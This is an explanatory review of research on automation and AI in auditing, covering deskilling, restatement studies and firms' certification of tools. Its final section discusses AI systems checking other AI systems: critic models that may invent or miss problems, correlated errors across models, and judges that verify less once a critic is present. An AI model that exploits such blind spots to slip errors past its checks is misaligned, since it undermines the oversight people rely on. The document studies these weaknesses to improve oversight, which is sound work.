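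But effort can't be the whole explanation. In the experiments on AI advice, accepting the specialist's view should have taken about the same effort whether or not the specialist had used AI, yet the auditors discounted the AI-based advice more. Writing about their strongest skill changed how they weighed the advice without making the task easier. Auditors seem to have a separate dislike of AI, at least when it is used for judgments they regard as their own.

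How much auditors trust software probably depends on the task. Whether a table gives 533 tonnes or 353 is a matter of fact, and few auditors would feel that software threatened their expertise by reading it, but choosing a discount rate takes judgment and experience. If so, auditors would be most likely to trust software too much on routine matching, which is most of what monitoring systems do, and too little on estimates. This is only a plausible reading of separate studies, because no single experiment has compared the two tasks with the same auditors.

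Two of the results do look inconsistent. In the false positive experiment, a tool's error rate affected how seriously auditors took it, while the crowdworkers weren't influenced by whether the AI got its first three answers right. But three answers may be too few to change anyone's mind. The crowdworkers could also check each figure against the table in under a minute, so they had less need of the AI's track record than an auditor deciding whether to spend two days on a red flag.

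The studies also differ in their results on rewards, but they rewarded different things. Crowdworkers could earn a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate, which gave them no particular reason to challenge the AI. Barr-Pulliam and colleagues consistently rewarded auditors for skepticism itself.

Researchers could separate the effects of effort and aversion by giving auditors the same conclusion from either software or a human colleague. Half the auditors would be told that an account was fine, and the other half that it needed more work. If auditors discounted the software's conclusion in both cases, they would be averse to the software. If they discounted it only when the account needed more work, they would probably be trying to avoid that work.

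## Do auditors lose the ability to check without the system?

Auditors who leave a task to software for years probably lose some of their skill at it, and those who start their careers with the software may never learn the task. The evidence comes mostly from interviews and comparisons between firms. No published study appears to have compared how well auditors find errors unaided before and after their firm automated the work.

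### The theory of technology dominance

In the 1980s, the major accounting firms promoted expert systems, programs that apply specialists' knowledge, as a way to cut labour costs and share scarce expertise. A decade later, the firms had almost abandoned them. Arnold and Sutton proposed the theory of technology dominance in 1998 to explain why, and to predict how such systems would affect the people who used them. *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance* (Sutton, Arnold and Holt, 2022; published in a journal in 2023) added an account of the causes.

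The theory begins with the conditions under which professionals rely on a system, meaning that they let its reasoning and output shape their own judgment. This is broader than the auditor's sense of reliance, which is doing less testing. According to the theory, among people with little or moderate experience, those with the least rely on the system most. More experienced people tend to rely on it when the task is hard, they know the system well, and it seems to reason as an expert would. Two experiments tested most of these conditions together, and the results supported them. The researchers couldn't test the effect of familiarity because every participant claimed to know the system well.

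Developers build audit tools for hard tasks and try to make the tools familiar and sensible. If the theory is right, experienced auditors will therefore rely most on the best tools and get the least practice working without them.

Novices have a different problem because they don't know what a reasonable answer from the software looks like. For example, software might ask a first-year auditor to rate a client's payment controls and then calculate that 12 invoices should be tested. An expert would see that 12 is too few for a company with forty unexplained overrides. A novice might accept the number, and may have given the software a bad rating to begin with. In a 2011 experiment by Seow, described by Sutton and colleagues, people assessing a company's controls missed more weaknesses when the software took them through a fixed list than when they could add their own.

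Experts should do better than novices, because they can question the system's advice. Arnold and Sutton's ideal was an "electronic colleague" that explains its reasoning and leaves the expert partly in control. A 2004 study of insolvency specialists found that advice from an intelligent system reduced experts' biases but increased novices'. However, a busy expert who trusts the system may start leaving the decisions to it. Sutton and colleagues call this a "skill layoff". The expert stops practising and learning from new cases, and eventually the system can mislead her much as it would a novice.

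Finally, the theory predicts that the whole profession's knowledge may stagnate. Experts improve their methods partly by disagreeing about them, and they may disagree less if they all learned from the same system. If every firm's software looks for invoices split to stay under an approval limit, someone still has to notice when thieves switch to another scheme. This prediction is very hard to test because nobody can observe the ideas auditors would otherwise have had. Sutton and colleagues allow that building new systems may itself advance a field. Process mining, which lets auditors examine the path of every purchase, is arguably an example.

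Some newer parts of the theory are speculative. They borrow from research on search engines and automated warning systems, and Sutton and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to check whether those findings apply to professionals using decision aids.

### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

Deskilling can mean losing a skill or never learning it. An auditor who traced invoices by hand for 15 years but hasn't done it since 2019 might fail the same test today as one who joined the firm in 2022 and has never done it. The first could probably recover the skill with some practice, while the second needs someone to teach her. If the first auditor retires, there may be nobody left to teach her.

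The two also require different studies. Researchers could measure what the older auditor had lost by testing her before and after automation. The younger auditor might get the same low score both times, so researchers would have to compare her with auditors who learned to check by hand.

A 2008 experiment by McCall and colleagues shows how someone might fail to learn a skill. One group of management accountants learned with a searchable knowledge system and another with printed materials. The first group did better on projects while they had the system. But Sutton and colleagues report that this group remembered less and performed worse several weeks later, when neither group had any materials. A manager who looked only at the projects would have concluded that the system was good for training.

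### What auditors know without their software

The best study of auditors, *Audit Support System Design and the Declarative Knowledge of Long-Term Users* (Dowling, Leech and Moroney, 2008), tested the knowledge of auditors from three major international firms. All three firms had audit support systems, which guide auditors through their work, but some systems gave more guidance than others. The researchers asked the auditors to list, without their system, the key business risks in an industry they knew. Auditors whose systems normally gave little guidance listed more of the relevant risks.

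This fits the theory, but the study compared firms rather than following the same people over time. With only three firms, the difference could come from recruitment or training. A firm might also choose a more restrictive system because its staff know less. Listing risks is a different task from finding an error in a client's accounts, and someone could be good at only one of them. The software was nearly two decades older than today's AI tools.

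For *Continued use of intelligent decision aids and auditor knowledge*, Axelsen (2012) interviewed 19 senior auditors in three offices and analysed the transcripts with text-analysis software. The results linked lower knowledge, both of facts and of how to do tasks, to aids that did more of the routine work, to greater dependence on them and to longer use. But the analysis measured what auditors said about knowledge, which may differ from what they knew. In Axelsen's later thesis, senior auditors complained that the people rising through the ranks knew less than before, but senior people in many professions would probably say the same with or without software.

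Junior auditors give conflicting accounts of their own abilities. Dowling and Leech (2014), in *A big 4 firm's use of information technology*, studied a new support system at one of the four largest accounting firms. According to Sutton and colleagues' summary, the firm's junior auditors felt they were better than their predecessors because the work had become easier, while more experienced colleagues doubted that the juniors could do it without the system. In a 2020 study by Stensjö, junior auditors admitted that they didn't really know what they were doing when they completed automated tasks. Their admission probably deserves more weight than the confidence of the juniors in the earlier study, because people rarely gain by admitting incompetence to a researcher.

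Danish auditors were fairly relaxed about the risk of deskilling, according to a survey that van Liempd and Theis (2022) describe in the newspaper article *Digitale beslutningsværktøjer i videnbrancher kan føre til teknologidominans*. The respondents, who ranged from assistants to partners, generally thought digital decision tools were good for learning in the profession, though slightly less so for junior auditors. Senior auditors and respondents who seldom used the tools were considerably more worried about deskilling.

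This split is hard to interpret. Heavy users may know the tools best, or they may have lost the most skill without noticing. Light users may have good reasons to worry, or they may avoid the tools because they already disliked them. The article also doesn't report how many auditors responded.

For the most recent of these studies, *AI Use in Auditing* (2025), Seethamraju and Hecimovic interviewed 14 people, mostly at the largest audit firms. The firms used AI for narrow tasks, such as a first pass at testing operating expenses, and had an auditor review the results. One firm's AI platform had more than 10,000 users in 14 countries. The interviewees were confident that they could manage the risk of deskilling by limiting what the tools did, generally keeping their use optional, and training junior staff in technology.

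Seethamraju and Hecimovic observed no loss of competence but thought one might appear as the tools became more powerful. They also cautioned that the firms' claims may be optimistic. Half the interviewees were partners, whose firms present these tools to clients as a benefit. The firms also relied on reviewers who had learned the tasks by doing them manually, which may work well for today's managers but leaves open how their successors will learn to review.

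### The accountants who forgot a step

The most detailed evidence of lost skill comes from accountants rather than auditors. In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) studied an accounting firm in Northern Europe with nearly 1,000 employees, carrying out 25 interviews between 2016 and 2020. They had set out to study automation in general, and found the problem by chance when three experienced accountants said they were struggling with a task that software used to do for them.

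The task was managing the records of clients' fixed assets, such as buildings, cars and machines. A company may write down an asset's value at different speeds in its accounts and its tax returns. If it buys a machine for €100,000, it might write off €10,000 a year in its accounts, while the tax rules might let it write off 25% of the remaining value each year. After two years, it has written off €20,000 in its accounts and €43,750 in its tax returns. Someone has to record the €23,750 difference, update it every year, and do the same for every other asset. Otherwise, the mismatch can grow for years and become very hard to trace.

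In 2008 the firm adopted software that did all this. The accountants entered each asset's price and depreciation method, and the software produced a report laid out like the official tax form. It also incorporated changes in the law and suggested answers to questions from the tax office. One accountant, whom the researchers call Sue, said "you didn't have to think about anything at all".

Seven years later, managers replaced it with a general accounting system to standardise the firm's IT. (*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier account of the case, says the firm had used the software for over a decade.) The new system had no functions for fixed assets, so the accountants went back to spreadsheets. Some months later, clients and the tax agency began to ask about mismatches in the balance sheets. Nobody had recorded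 the differences between the accounting and tax figures, which the old software had done automatically. Another accountant, Amy, said they hadn't even known they should do it.

The firm had to call in consultants from the old software's vendor, who traced the missing figures and produced correct tax reports. The accountants then had to relearn the task. They opened old client records in the discontinued software to work out how it had reached its figures, studied the tax rules, and went to training that managers now made compulsory. By mid-2017, about two years after the firm withdrew the software, their skills were clearly improving.

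### How the skill disappeared

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe two ways to deal with a burdensome task. An accountant can do it carefully and get better at it, which slowly makes it easier, or she can leave it to software, which makes it easier at once. Leaving it to software is often sensible, but it can start a loop:

reliance → complacency → less checking and study → less skill → harder to work by hand → more reliance

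Amy often stopped listening during internal training because she felt the software already had the answers. When the tax office asked questions, her colleague Mary copied and pasted the software's suggested replies. Each year without practice would have made it harder to go back to doing the task by hand, giving them another reason to use the software.

A similar loop affected the managers. The software saved time and prevented errors, so they saw no reason to enforce training. They had appointed one accountant to attend outside courses and teach the others, but they only encouraged everyone else to attend and never tested what anyone had learned. The accountant left soon after the firm dropped the software, taking much of the remaining expertise.

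Nobody noticed the loss because the software worked. Before 2008, the tax office had often asked about mistakes and unclear entries in the reports. Answering these questions was annoying, but it exercised the accountants' knowledge. The software eliminated most of them. It could also show the reasoning behind its calculations, which the accountants found reassuring but rarely looked up.

The accountants also couldn't notice that they had forgotten a step if they didn't know it existed. The head of the unit, who was skilled at the task herself, was surprised by how little they knew. When she asked one of them where some numbers in a tax report came from, a question somebody could have asked years earlier, the accountant said they came from the software's report.

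### What the case means for auditors

The case is good evidence that this loss can happen, but it doesn't show how common or large the loss is. It covers one firm, and the researchers relied on people's memories because nobody had tested the accountants in 2008. Some of the trouble may have come from the new system or from the departure of the in-house expert. The case also mixes the two kinds of deskilling. Sue had years of experience with fixed assets and became unsure how to handle them, whereas Amy and Mary joined the unit around when the software arrived and never learned the finer points.

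However, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues' 2018 paper cites one study in which a company-wide business system did not deskill employees, and another in which employees knew less about their task but more about the software. Knowing the software might help an auditor discover that the supplier rule misses people who get their roles through a domain group. But she can't recognise a wrong answer unless she also knows what the right one would be.

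The firm's clients probably received better tax reports for seven years, and the lost skill caused visible harm only when the firm withdrew the software. An accounting firm might reasonably accept that risk and keep the software. But an auditor has to judge whether the output is right even while the software is running. If an update in 2012 had stopped recording the tax differences, an auditor who had learned the task from the software might not have known that anything was missing.

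### The missing measurement

Researchers could measure whether auditors lose the ability to check records by hand by giving them files with planted errors before a firm automates its testing, and different but equally hard files a year later, both times without the software. Testing a similar group that kept working by hand would show how much scores change without automation. To find out whether new auditors learn the skill, researchers would also need to test recruits who trained with the software and recruits who trained without it.

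This would not be technically difficult, but firms have little reason to volunteer. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues point out that many organisations would be reluctant to reveal a loss of skill because it could damage their reputation. A firm that tells clients its audits are better with AI would not want to report that its auditors find fewer errors without it.

Medical researchers have come closer to testing this. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious areas on the video. Reiss reports in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors' tumor detection skills, study finds* that four centres in Poland began using such software routinely in late 2021. The doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. In a study published in August 2025, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues compared these with colonoscopies done before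 the software was introduced.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a study of 19 doctors and 1,443 colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of unaided colonoscopies before they started using AI, and in 22.4% afterwards. HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but the true fall could be small.

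The study was observational, so the patients in the two periods may have differed. Nobody knows how many adenomas they had, and a lower detection rate could mean that there were fewer to find. The odds of finding an adenoma were 3.6 times as high in patients aged 60 or over as in younger patients. But if doctors found adenomas in 15% of younger patients, the share of older patients would have had to drop from about 56% to 31% for age to explain the whole fall. The researchers also still found a decline after adjusting for age and sex. Differences they didn't measure and other changes at the centres during the same months are harder to rule out.

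Even if AI caused the decline, the doctors may have kept their skill but looked less carefully when the software was off, because they were used to waiting for it to mark something. Romańczyk suspected overreliance was part of the cause, according to Fortune (2025). A doctor who has stopped looking carefully might recover as soon as someone points it out, while one who can no longer recognise an adenoma needs retraining. The study can't distinguish the two, and it was too short to show whether the decline lasted.

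A later trial in Norway found no decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
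|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found that the less experienced doctors did about as well after AI as before it. The experienced doctors did slightly worse. Their drop could easily be due to chance, but the trial's margin of error also includes a true fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the one in Poland.

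Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still switching between aided and unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped using AI altogether, which may have given them time to readjust. Or the experienced Norwegians may never have relied on the AI much, since it didn't improve their results, and the theory of technology dominance predicts no deskilling without reliance. A three-year Japanese study also found that unaided detection held up, which an editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls reassuring. But the doctors also gained three years of experience, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

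Auditors might do better or worse than these doctors. An auditor who has forgotten how to trace a payment can spend an afternoon looking it up, which a doctor can't do during a colonoscopy. But the doctors in both studies kept doing some procedures unaided, while an auditor whose software tests every payment might go years without tracing one by hand.

### Which skills can auditors drop?

Auditors can lose some skills without harm, such as adding up long columns of figures by hand, and the time they would spend practising could go to something more useful. One partner interviewed by Seethamraju and Hecimovic expected the skills behind "repetitive mundane tasks" to become obsolete, and thought this wouldn't matter because junior auditors were learning so many technical skills instead. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues agree that people should let truly obsolete skills go, but object when workers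 remain accountable for tasks they no longer understand.

External auditors are accountable for their opinion whatever software they use, so they need to know what the system is supposed to do, well enough to notice a missing step. They also need to be able to trace a transaction to evidence outside the system, such as a bank statement or a delivery, and to work out some of the answers independently. Finally, they need to know how people cheat, because software designed to detect one scheme won't alert them when it misses another.

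Speed matters much less. An auditor who needs an hour and a spreadsheet to calculate the tax difference on one machine can still check the software on a sample of ten. She doesn't have to calculate it for all 4,000 machines, as the accountants of 2007 might have done. The skill she needs is therefore easier to keep than the old one, though it still takes some practice. A firm also shouldn't rely on a single expert for it, since that person may resign.

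It is harder to say whether auditors can learn judgment without first doing the mundane work. The same partner who expected mundane skills to become obsolete also said that auditors need experience of the manual processes. Someone who has matched 500 invoices by hand has seen what ordinary mistakes look like, and that may be how she recognises an unusual one. If so, it can be worth doing a task by hand, at least at first, even when the software does it better.

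Better software might teach some of this. *Can Knowledge-Based Systems Be Designed to Counteract Deskilling Effects?* describes an experiment in which novice accounting professionals spent three days working through re-enacted client engagements. It reports that they organised their knowledge more like experts when the system had a redesigned interface or gave explanations automatically. The fixed-asset software could also give explanations, but only if the accountants asked, and they seldom did. The experiment didn't test whether the novices could find errors once the system was gone.

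## Do audits get better overall when they are automated?

Audits probably got somewhat better when firms began using AI in the 2010s. Clients of the audit firms and offices that hired AI specialists were less likely to have to correct serious errors in their accounts later. But these corrections cover only the errors that somebody found. When their regulator asked in 2024, the largest audit firms in the United Kingdom were not formally measuring whether their tools improved audits.

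### Audit firms that hired AI specialists

Outsiders rarely know which tools an audit firm used on which audit, so researchers look for indirect signs. *Is artificial intelligence improving the audit process?* (Fedyk, Hodson and colleagues, 2022) used a database of more than 310,000 CVs from the 36 largest audit firms in the United States. The researchers searched the CVs for terms such as "machine learning" and calculated what share of each firm's staff worked on AI. That share rose from 0.08% in 2010 to 0.37% in 2019. They then checked how often the firms' clients restated their accounts, that is, corrected figures they had already published.

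Audit clients restated about 14% of their annual accounts. The rate was 5 percentage points, or about a third, lower when the audit firm's share of AI workers had grown by one standard deviation more over the previous three years. One standard deviation was only about 0.07% of the workforce, or seven people in a firm of 10,000. Seven people could build a tool that thousands of auditors use, and the 17 audit partners whom Fedyk and colleagues interviewed said firms develop AI centrally. Even so, the effect is very large for so few people, and a firm that hires them may also be spending more on quality in other ways.

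Some details suggest that AI itself led to fewer restatements. Hiring more software engineers or ordinary data analysts did not predict fewer restatements overall. The link with AI was also stronger in 2014–2017 than in 2010–2013, and stronger for older clients, which tend to have more data for the software to learn from.

But the result is less certain than the published margin of error suggests, because the calculation treats each client as separate evidence. The Big Four did about 80% of the audits, and all of a firm's clients in one year share the same figure for AI hiring, so for these four firms there are only 32 figures over eight years. The main analysis also doesn't remove lasting differences among the Big Four, so one well-run firm that happened to hire a lot of AI specialists could produce much of the effect. Restatements also fell by 2.3 points among clients of the smaller firms,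 which is somewhat reassuring.

Law and Shen (2024), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Shape Audit Firms?*, compared each audit office with its own past to account for lasting differences between offices. They studied 648 offices of 163 American firms from 2011 to 2019, and counted an office as using AI from the year it first hired an AI specialist.

| Outcome | Fedyk and colleagues: faster growth in the firm's share of AI workers | Law and Shen: the local office has hired an AI worker |
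|---|---|---|
| All restatements | 5.0 points lower | No significant change |
| Severe restatements | 1.4 points lower | 1.2 points lower |
| Restatements involving the SEC | 0.3 points lower | 1.0 point lower |
| Audit fees | 0.9% lower after one year, 2.1% after three | No significant change |
| Staff | Growth in accounting staff 7.1 points lower over four years | 4.3% more auditors |

The two studies agree most closely on severe restatements, which matter most because a company tells investors to stop relying on its old accounts. However, Law and Shen's result is statistically significant only by a lenient standard. Their estimated drop in restatements involving the SEC is larger than the average rate of such restatements, so it can be accurate only if the offices that hired AI workers started with an unusually high rate. Minor restatements rose by 1.9 points at these offices, although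 this could be chance. Perhaps the offices caught the worst errors and missed small ones, or perhaps their clients classified more of their errors as minor.

The studies differ on whether to measure AI at the level of the firm or the local office. When Fedyk and colleagues included both the firm's AI hiring and the office's, the office's hiring made almost no difference. This suggests that Law and Shen's office-level measure may miss most of what the software does. Law and Shen reply that firms build the tools nationally but local offices decide whether to use them, and the 11 partners they interviewed confirmed this. That is a good reason to study offices, but an office can use a national tool without hiring anyone to work on AI.

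Law and Shen also tested two kinds of audit opinion. One is the "going concern" warning, which an auditor gives when a client might not survive the next year. Offices with AI workers made about a third fewer mistakes, almost entirely because they gave fewer warnings to clients that then avoided bankruptcy. They were no better at warning clients that did go bankrupt. Fewer false alarms are welcome, but bankruptcy counts don't show whether an auditor was wrong to warn a company that barely survived. Fedyk and colleagues found no link between AI and going concern mistakes.

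In the other test, offices with AI workers were less likely to approve the internal controls of clients that a statistical model ranked among the riskiest 1%. This test measures agreement with the model, so auditors who use similar models might score better on it without finding more real weaknesses.

Clients' own AI made almost no difference to restatements in Fedyk and colleagues' data. Ashraf found fewer restatements with automated financial reporting, but Fedyk and colleagues' measure also includes AI that has nothing to do with reporting. A retailer, for example, might hire 50 AI specialists to recommend shoes to customers and still check its invoices by hand. In *Client AI Adoption and Auditing*, Park, Wu and colleagues use companies' annual reports to separate AI in internal processes from AI in products, which should make the comparison fairer.

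All these results depend on how companies and auditors chose each other. Careful companies may prefer auditors with advanced tools, and an audit firm that invests in AI may drop its riskiest clients. The partners in Law and Shen's study said AI had not changed which clients they accepted. The study's analysis of audit opinions compared the same clients over time, but its analysis of restatements did not.

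Both datasets end in 2019. The AI of that time mostly looked for unusual patterns in transactions or documents, and it could not carry out an audit procedure from start to finish as an AI agent might in 2026.

### Fewer errors, or fewer errors found?

A restatement happens only if the auditor misses an error and someone else, or the same auditor, finds it later:

restatement rate = share of audited accounts that still contain an error × chance that someone later finds it

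Suppose 20% of accounts contain an error after the audit, and someone later finds 70% of these errors. Companies will then restate 14% of accounts. If the restatement rate falls to 9%, this could mean that auditors improved and left errors in about 13% of accounts, or that errors remained in 20% of accounts and the chance of finding them dropped from 70% to 45%.

The second explanation is plausible because the audit firm that missed an error often returns the following year. If its software could not detect a certain kind of error in 2016, it probably couldn't in 2017 either. An auditor who trusts the software would have little reason to look for such errors by hand.

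Restatements involving the SEC help decide between the explanations, because the SEC doesn't rely on the audit firm's software. Both studies found fewer of these restatements, which favours the first explanation. But the evidence is weak, and SEC involvement sometimes means only that the regulator asked questions about a restatement.

Companies that change auditors would provide a better test. A new auditor brings different people and software, and may find errors its predecessor missed. If clients leaving audit firms that invested heavily in AI had as many old errors as other clients, part of the fall in restatements would be due to errors going undetected.

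### Better audits by weaker auditors

Even if automation improved audits, the auditors may have become worse at finding errors themselves. Suppose a client's accounts contain 100 errors, and an auditor working by hand finds 70. The firm then introduces software that finds 75. The auditor, now less skilled and less skeptical, finds only 10 of the 25 that the software misses. Together they find 85, so the number of missed errors falls from 30 to 15, even though the auditor's own detection rate has fallen from 70% to 40%.

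The loss matters for the kinds of error that the software can't detect. The auditor used to find 70 out of 100 such errors and now finds 40. In this example, automation still improves the audit overall unless more than a third of all errors are of these kinds.

The studies of restatements measure how people and software perform together, while a test of unaided skill measures only the people. The studies therefore don't contradict the experiments on alerts or the case of the accountants who forgot how to handle fixed assets. The combined result usually matters more to investors. But if thieves or dishonest managers learn what the software misses, the share of errors it can't detect may grow.

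Counting restatements also gives every severe one the same weight. Automation could prevent ten ordinary errors but allow one enormous fraud, and the count would still improve. Ashraf found that share prices fell more sharply when long-automated companies disclosed a weakness, which is a reason to study the size of failures too.

### Lower fees and fewer junior auditors?

Software can save a lot of time on some tasks. Law and Shen cite research by Christ and colleagues (2021) in which drones and automated counting cut the time for an inventory count from 681 hours to 19. But clients' fees may fall very little. Fedyk and colleagues found a first-year reduction worth about $24,000 on an average audit fee of $2.63 million, and Law and Shen found no significant reduction. The audit partners in Law and Shen's study said that AI was expensive and that someone still had to run the software, analyse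 its output and document the results.

Fedyk and colleagues found that hiring AI workers predicted slower staff growth at audit firms, mainly among juniors, whose growth was 11.8 percentage points lower over four years. One partner told them that an average auditor was now expected to handle up to ten clients, compared with three a decade earlier. If firms hire fewer juniors and give each auditor more clients, fewer people will learn to trace transactions by hand, and those who do will have less time to follow up anything unusual.

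Law and Shen found the opposite, with most of the extra jobs at junior and middle levels. They point out that a workforce can grow more slowly without shrinking. They also found that Fedyk and colleagues' result was sensitive to how the analysis separated a firm's size from its Big Four membership.

Law and Shen's own result has a similar weakness, because a growing office is more likely to hire all kinds of staff, including AI specialists. They therefore used the supply of people with IT degrees in each state to predict which offices would hire an AI specialist. This estimate implies that using AI more than doubles the number of auditors in an office, which is hard to believe. The estimate may reflect states where business was growing for other reasons.

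### How people behave when software checks them

Monitoring could also improve accounts by deterring cheating. In an experiment, Barr-Pulliam asked internal auditors whether a manager would cheat, but did not test managers.

The best-known experiment on managers is no longer usable because the journal retracted it in 2015. *Potential Functional and Dysfunctional Effects of Continuous Monitoring* (Hunton, Mauldin and Wheeler, 2008) reported that 72 managers manipulated earnings less under continuous monitoring but also became less willing to continue risky projects that were worth pursuing. According to Accounting Today's *American Accounting Association Retracts Articles By Professor Accused of Misconduct*, the association withdrew 25 articles because of a pattern of misconduct by Hunton and found no evidence that his co-authors knew.

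The retracted paper is not evidence that monitoring makes managers too cautious, and neither is a 2010 paper on continuous monitoring by the same three researchers, which its publisher also retracted. The retraction doesn't show that the findings were false, though. Monitoring may well have this effect, since a manager who has to explain every bad week might abandon a project that would pay off in three years. *Self-regulation of the academic accounting literature* warns that later papers may have relied on the retracted results, so a claim about deterrence can seem to have more support than it does.

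*Human vs. algorithmic auditors* (Protte and Djawadi, 2025) tested whether people cheat more when a machine checks them. In December 2023, 170 students at Paderborn University in Germany each drew a numbered card in private and reported the number on a computer. One student per session won €15 times the number they reported, up to €90. Nearly all the cards were 2s, although the students didn't know this, so the researchers could tell who had lied.

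Either a person or a simple rule-based program then checked the winner's report. Higher numbers were more likely to trigger a check, and bigger lies were more likely to bring a penalty. A student who drew a 2 and reported a 6 had a 60% chance of being checked and, if checked, a two-thirds chance of a penalty, so the overall risk of a penalty was 40%. The penalty reduced the prize to €15, so lying was worth €60 on average, compared with €30 for telling the truth.

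Half the groups knew these rules. The others knew only that a person or a machine would decide whether to check the card and reduce the prize.

| Who checked, and whether students knew the rules | Honest | Lied a little | Reported a 6 falsely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, known rules | 52% | 35% | 13% |
| Machine, known rules | 51% | 39% | 10% |
| Person, unknown rules | 61% | 19% | 21% |
| Machine, unknown rules | 42% | 11% | 47% |

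When students knew the rules, it made little difference whether a person or a machine checked them. Students who didn't know the rules told bigger lies when a machine checked them. The share who lied at all did not differ significantly among the four groups. Among students who didn't know the rules, reports were too high by an average of 2.2 with the machine and 1.2 with the person, including reports from honest students.

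This result needs replication. It is based on 18 of 38 students falsely reporting a 6 to the machine, compared with 9 of 43 to the person. The researchers had not registered their hypotheses in advance, and the comparisons between person and machine only just reached statistical significance. Students who could lose part of a prize also risk much less than employees who could lose their jobs or go to prison.

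Still, the experiment suggests a problem with keeping a monitoring system's rules secret. A thief who doesn't know the alert limit will find it harder to split invoices to stay under it, but people who can't work out how to cheat safely may cheat on a larger scale or not at all. A company might accept the risk of larger thefts if its software and auditors do detect them, since one large theft may be easier to detect than several small ones.

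Perhaps the company could explain in general terms how the monitoring works and what happens to people it catches, while keeping the exact limits secret. The experiment didn't test this. It also had no unchecked group, so it can't show how much either kind of checking deterred people.

Employees' feelings about monitoring may also matter. Protte and Djawadi cite research finding that workers often disliked electronic surveillance and that it was sometimes associated with stronger intentions to misbehave at work. A nightly check of invoices is less intrusive than a camera or a keystroke counter, but employees who feel distrusted may not make the distinction.

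### What the audit firms measure

An audit firm could learn much more about its tools than researchers can from CVs, because it knows which teams used each tool and what those teams found. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the UK, asked the six largest firms (BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC) how they approve and monitor their tools. The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) found that none of them formally measured how the tools affected audit quality.

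The firms did check whether the tools worked. Before a new tool goes to many audit teams, a central group "certifies" it. For a tool that looks for unusual journal entries, staff might run it on data with a known correct output and compare the results, or read its code. Specialists in audit methods take part in the approval, and the firm often tries the tool on a few audits first. The firm usually recertifies a tool after a significant change.

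The FRC found gaps in how firms certified their tools. Some firms had never put certain older tools through the formal process. Only two firms recorded a tool's limitations on the certification form, while the others said they explained limitations in training or guidance. Audit teams that wrote their own tests usually had to certify them themselves, but the wording of some forms made filling them in seem optional. One firm recertified every tool at least once every three years, which would catch a tool that hadn't been updated when the firm's audit methods changed.

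Once a tool was in use, the firms mostly counted how many teams used it. They did this only for the more popular tools, typically to manage software licences. One firm compared usage with targets. Targets could do harm if they encourage teams to use a tool on audits it doesn't suit, and a tool that every team uses may still have no effect on what auditors find.

Certification can't show whether automation improves audits overall, either. Suppose a tool correctly flags 40 journal entries, and a tired auditor dismisses all of them. The tool worked as certified, but it didn't improve the audit. Automation bias, excessive reliance and lost skill all involve how people use a tool, so a firm could certify every tool perfectly and still know nothing about these problems.

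The partners whom Law and Shen interviewed in the United States agreed that AI had improved audit quality. They may be right, and they have seen many more audits than any researcher. But they also sell audits, and if their firms measure as little as the British ones did, their opinion is based on impressions and deserves less trust.

The firms answered the FRC in spring 2024, and the FRC cautions that their processes may have changed since. The firms then used generative AI only to assist staff, for example through chatbots, and were planning to add AI risks such as bias and unexplained outputs to their certification process. The FRC urged them to do so soon because they were already using machine learning tools in audits. The FRC (2025) published its first guidance on AI in audits alongside the review, and added guidance on generative and agentic AI in 2026.

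Firms that already run pilots could measure the effect by choosing at random which audits get a new tool first. If a firm measured only restatements, it would need about 630 audits with the tool and 630 without it to have a good chance of detecting a fall in the restatement rate from 14% to 9%. It would then have to wait up to three years for the errors to emerge. Independent reviewers could provide results sooner by checking some files from both groups for missed errors. The firm would also have to include difficult audits. Some firms told the FRC that they may run pilots on lower-risk clients, where a tool has fewer serious errors to find.

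## Can one AI system be an independent check on another?

One AI system can catch many of another's mistakes, but the two are rarely independent, because different models tend to get the same things wrong. In tests published in 2026, panels of 9 to 32 language models were equivalent to only two or three independent judges. Two models agreeing that nothing is wrong is therefore weaker evidence than two independent judges agreeing.

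People use AI to check AI because there is too much to check by hand. If an AI agent approves 2,000 supplier invoices a day and a person needs five minutes to check each one, the company would need 21 people to check them all. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem at OpenAI, where AI systems quickly produce more code than people can review thoroughly. Researchers have proposed several ways for AI to do part of the checking, and each leaves a different job for the human.

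### A critic that helps a person judge

The simplest proposal is to have a second model criticise the work of the first. Suppose our invoice agent approves a bill for 48 machines. The critic reads the same documents and writes that the delivery note lists only 40. A person then checks the delivery note to see whether the critic is right. The person has to confirm the error rather than find it, but still has to notice when the critic invents a problem or misses one.

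*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained critic models to help people assess code that other models had written. By November 2025, an AI reviewer was examining every proposed change to the company's internal code, according to a talk by Trębacz (2025). More than 80% of developers' reactions were positive. But the reviewer and the writer were the same Codex model, and positive reactions don't show how many bugs it missed in both roles. Trębacz lists over-reliance by developers among the new risks.

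A critic is only useful if the judge checks what it says. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested this with weaker AI models as judges, on programming problems and logic puzzles that have known answers. Adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings, reducing the share of wrong answers the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. In these pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge verified its claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less once it had a critic. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but a human auditor who accepts the critic's remark without opening the delivery note would make the same mistake.

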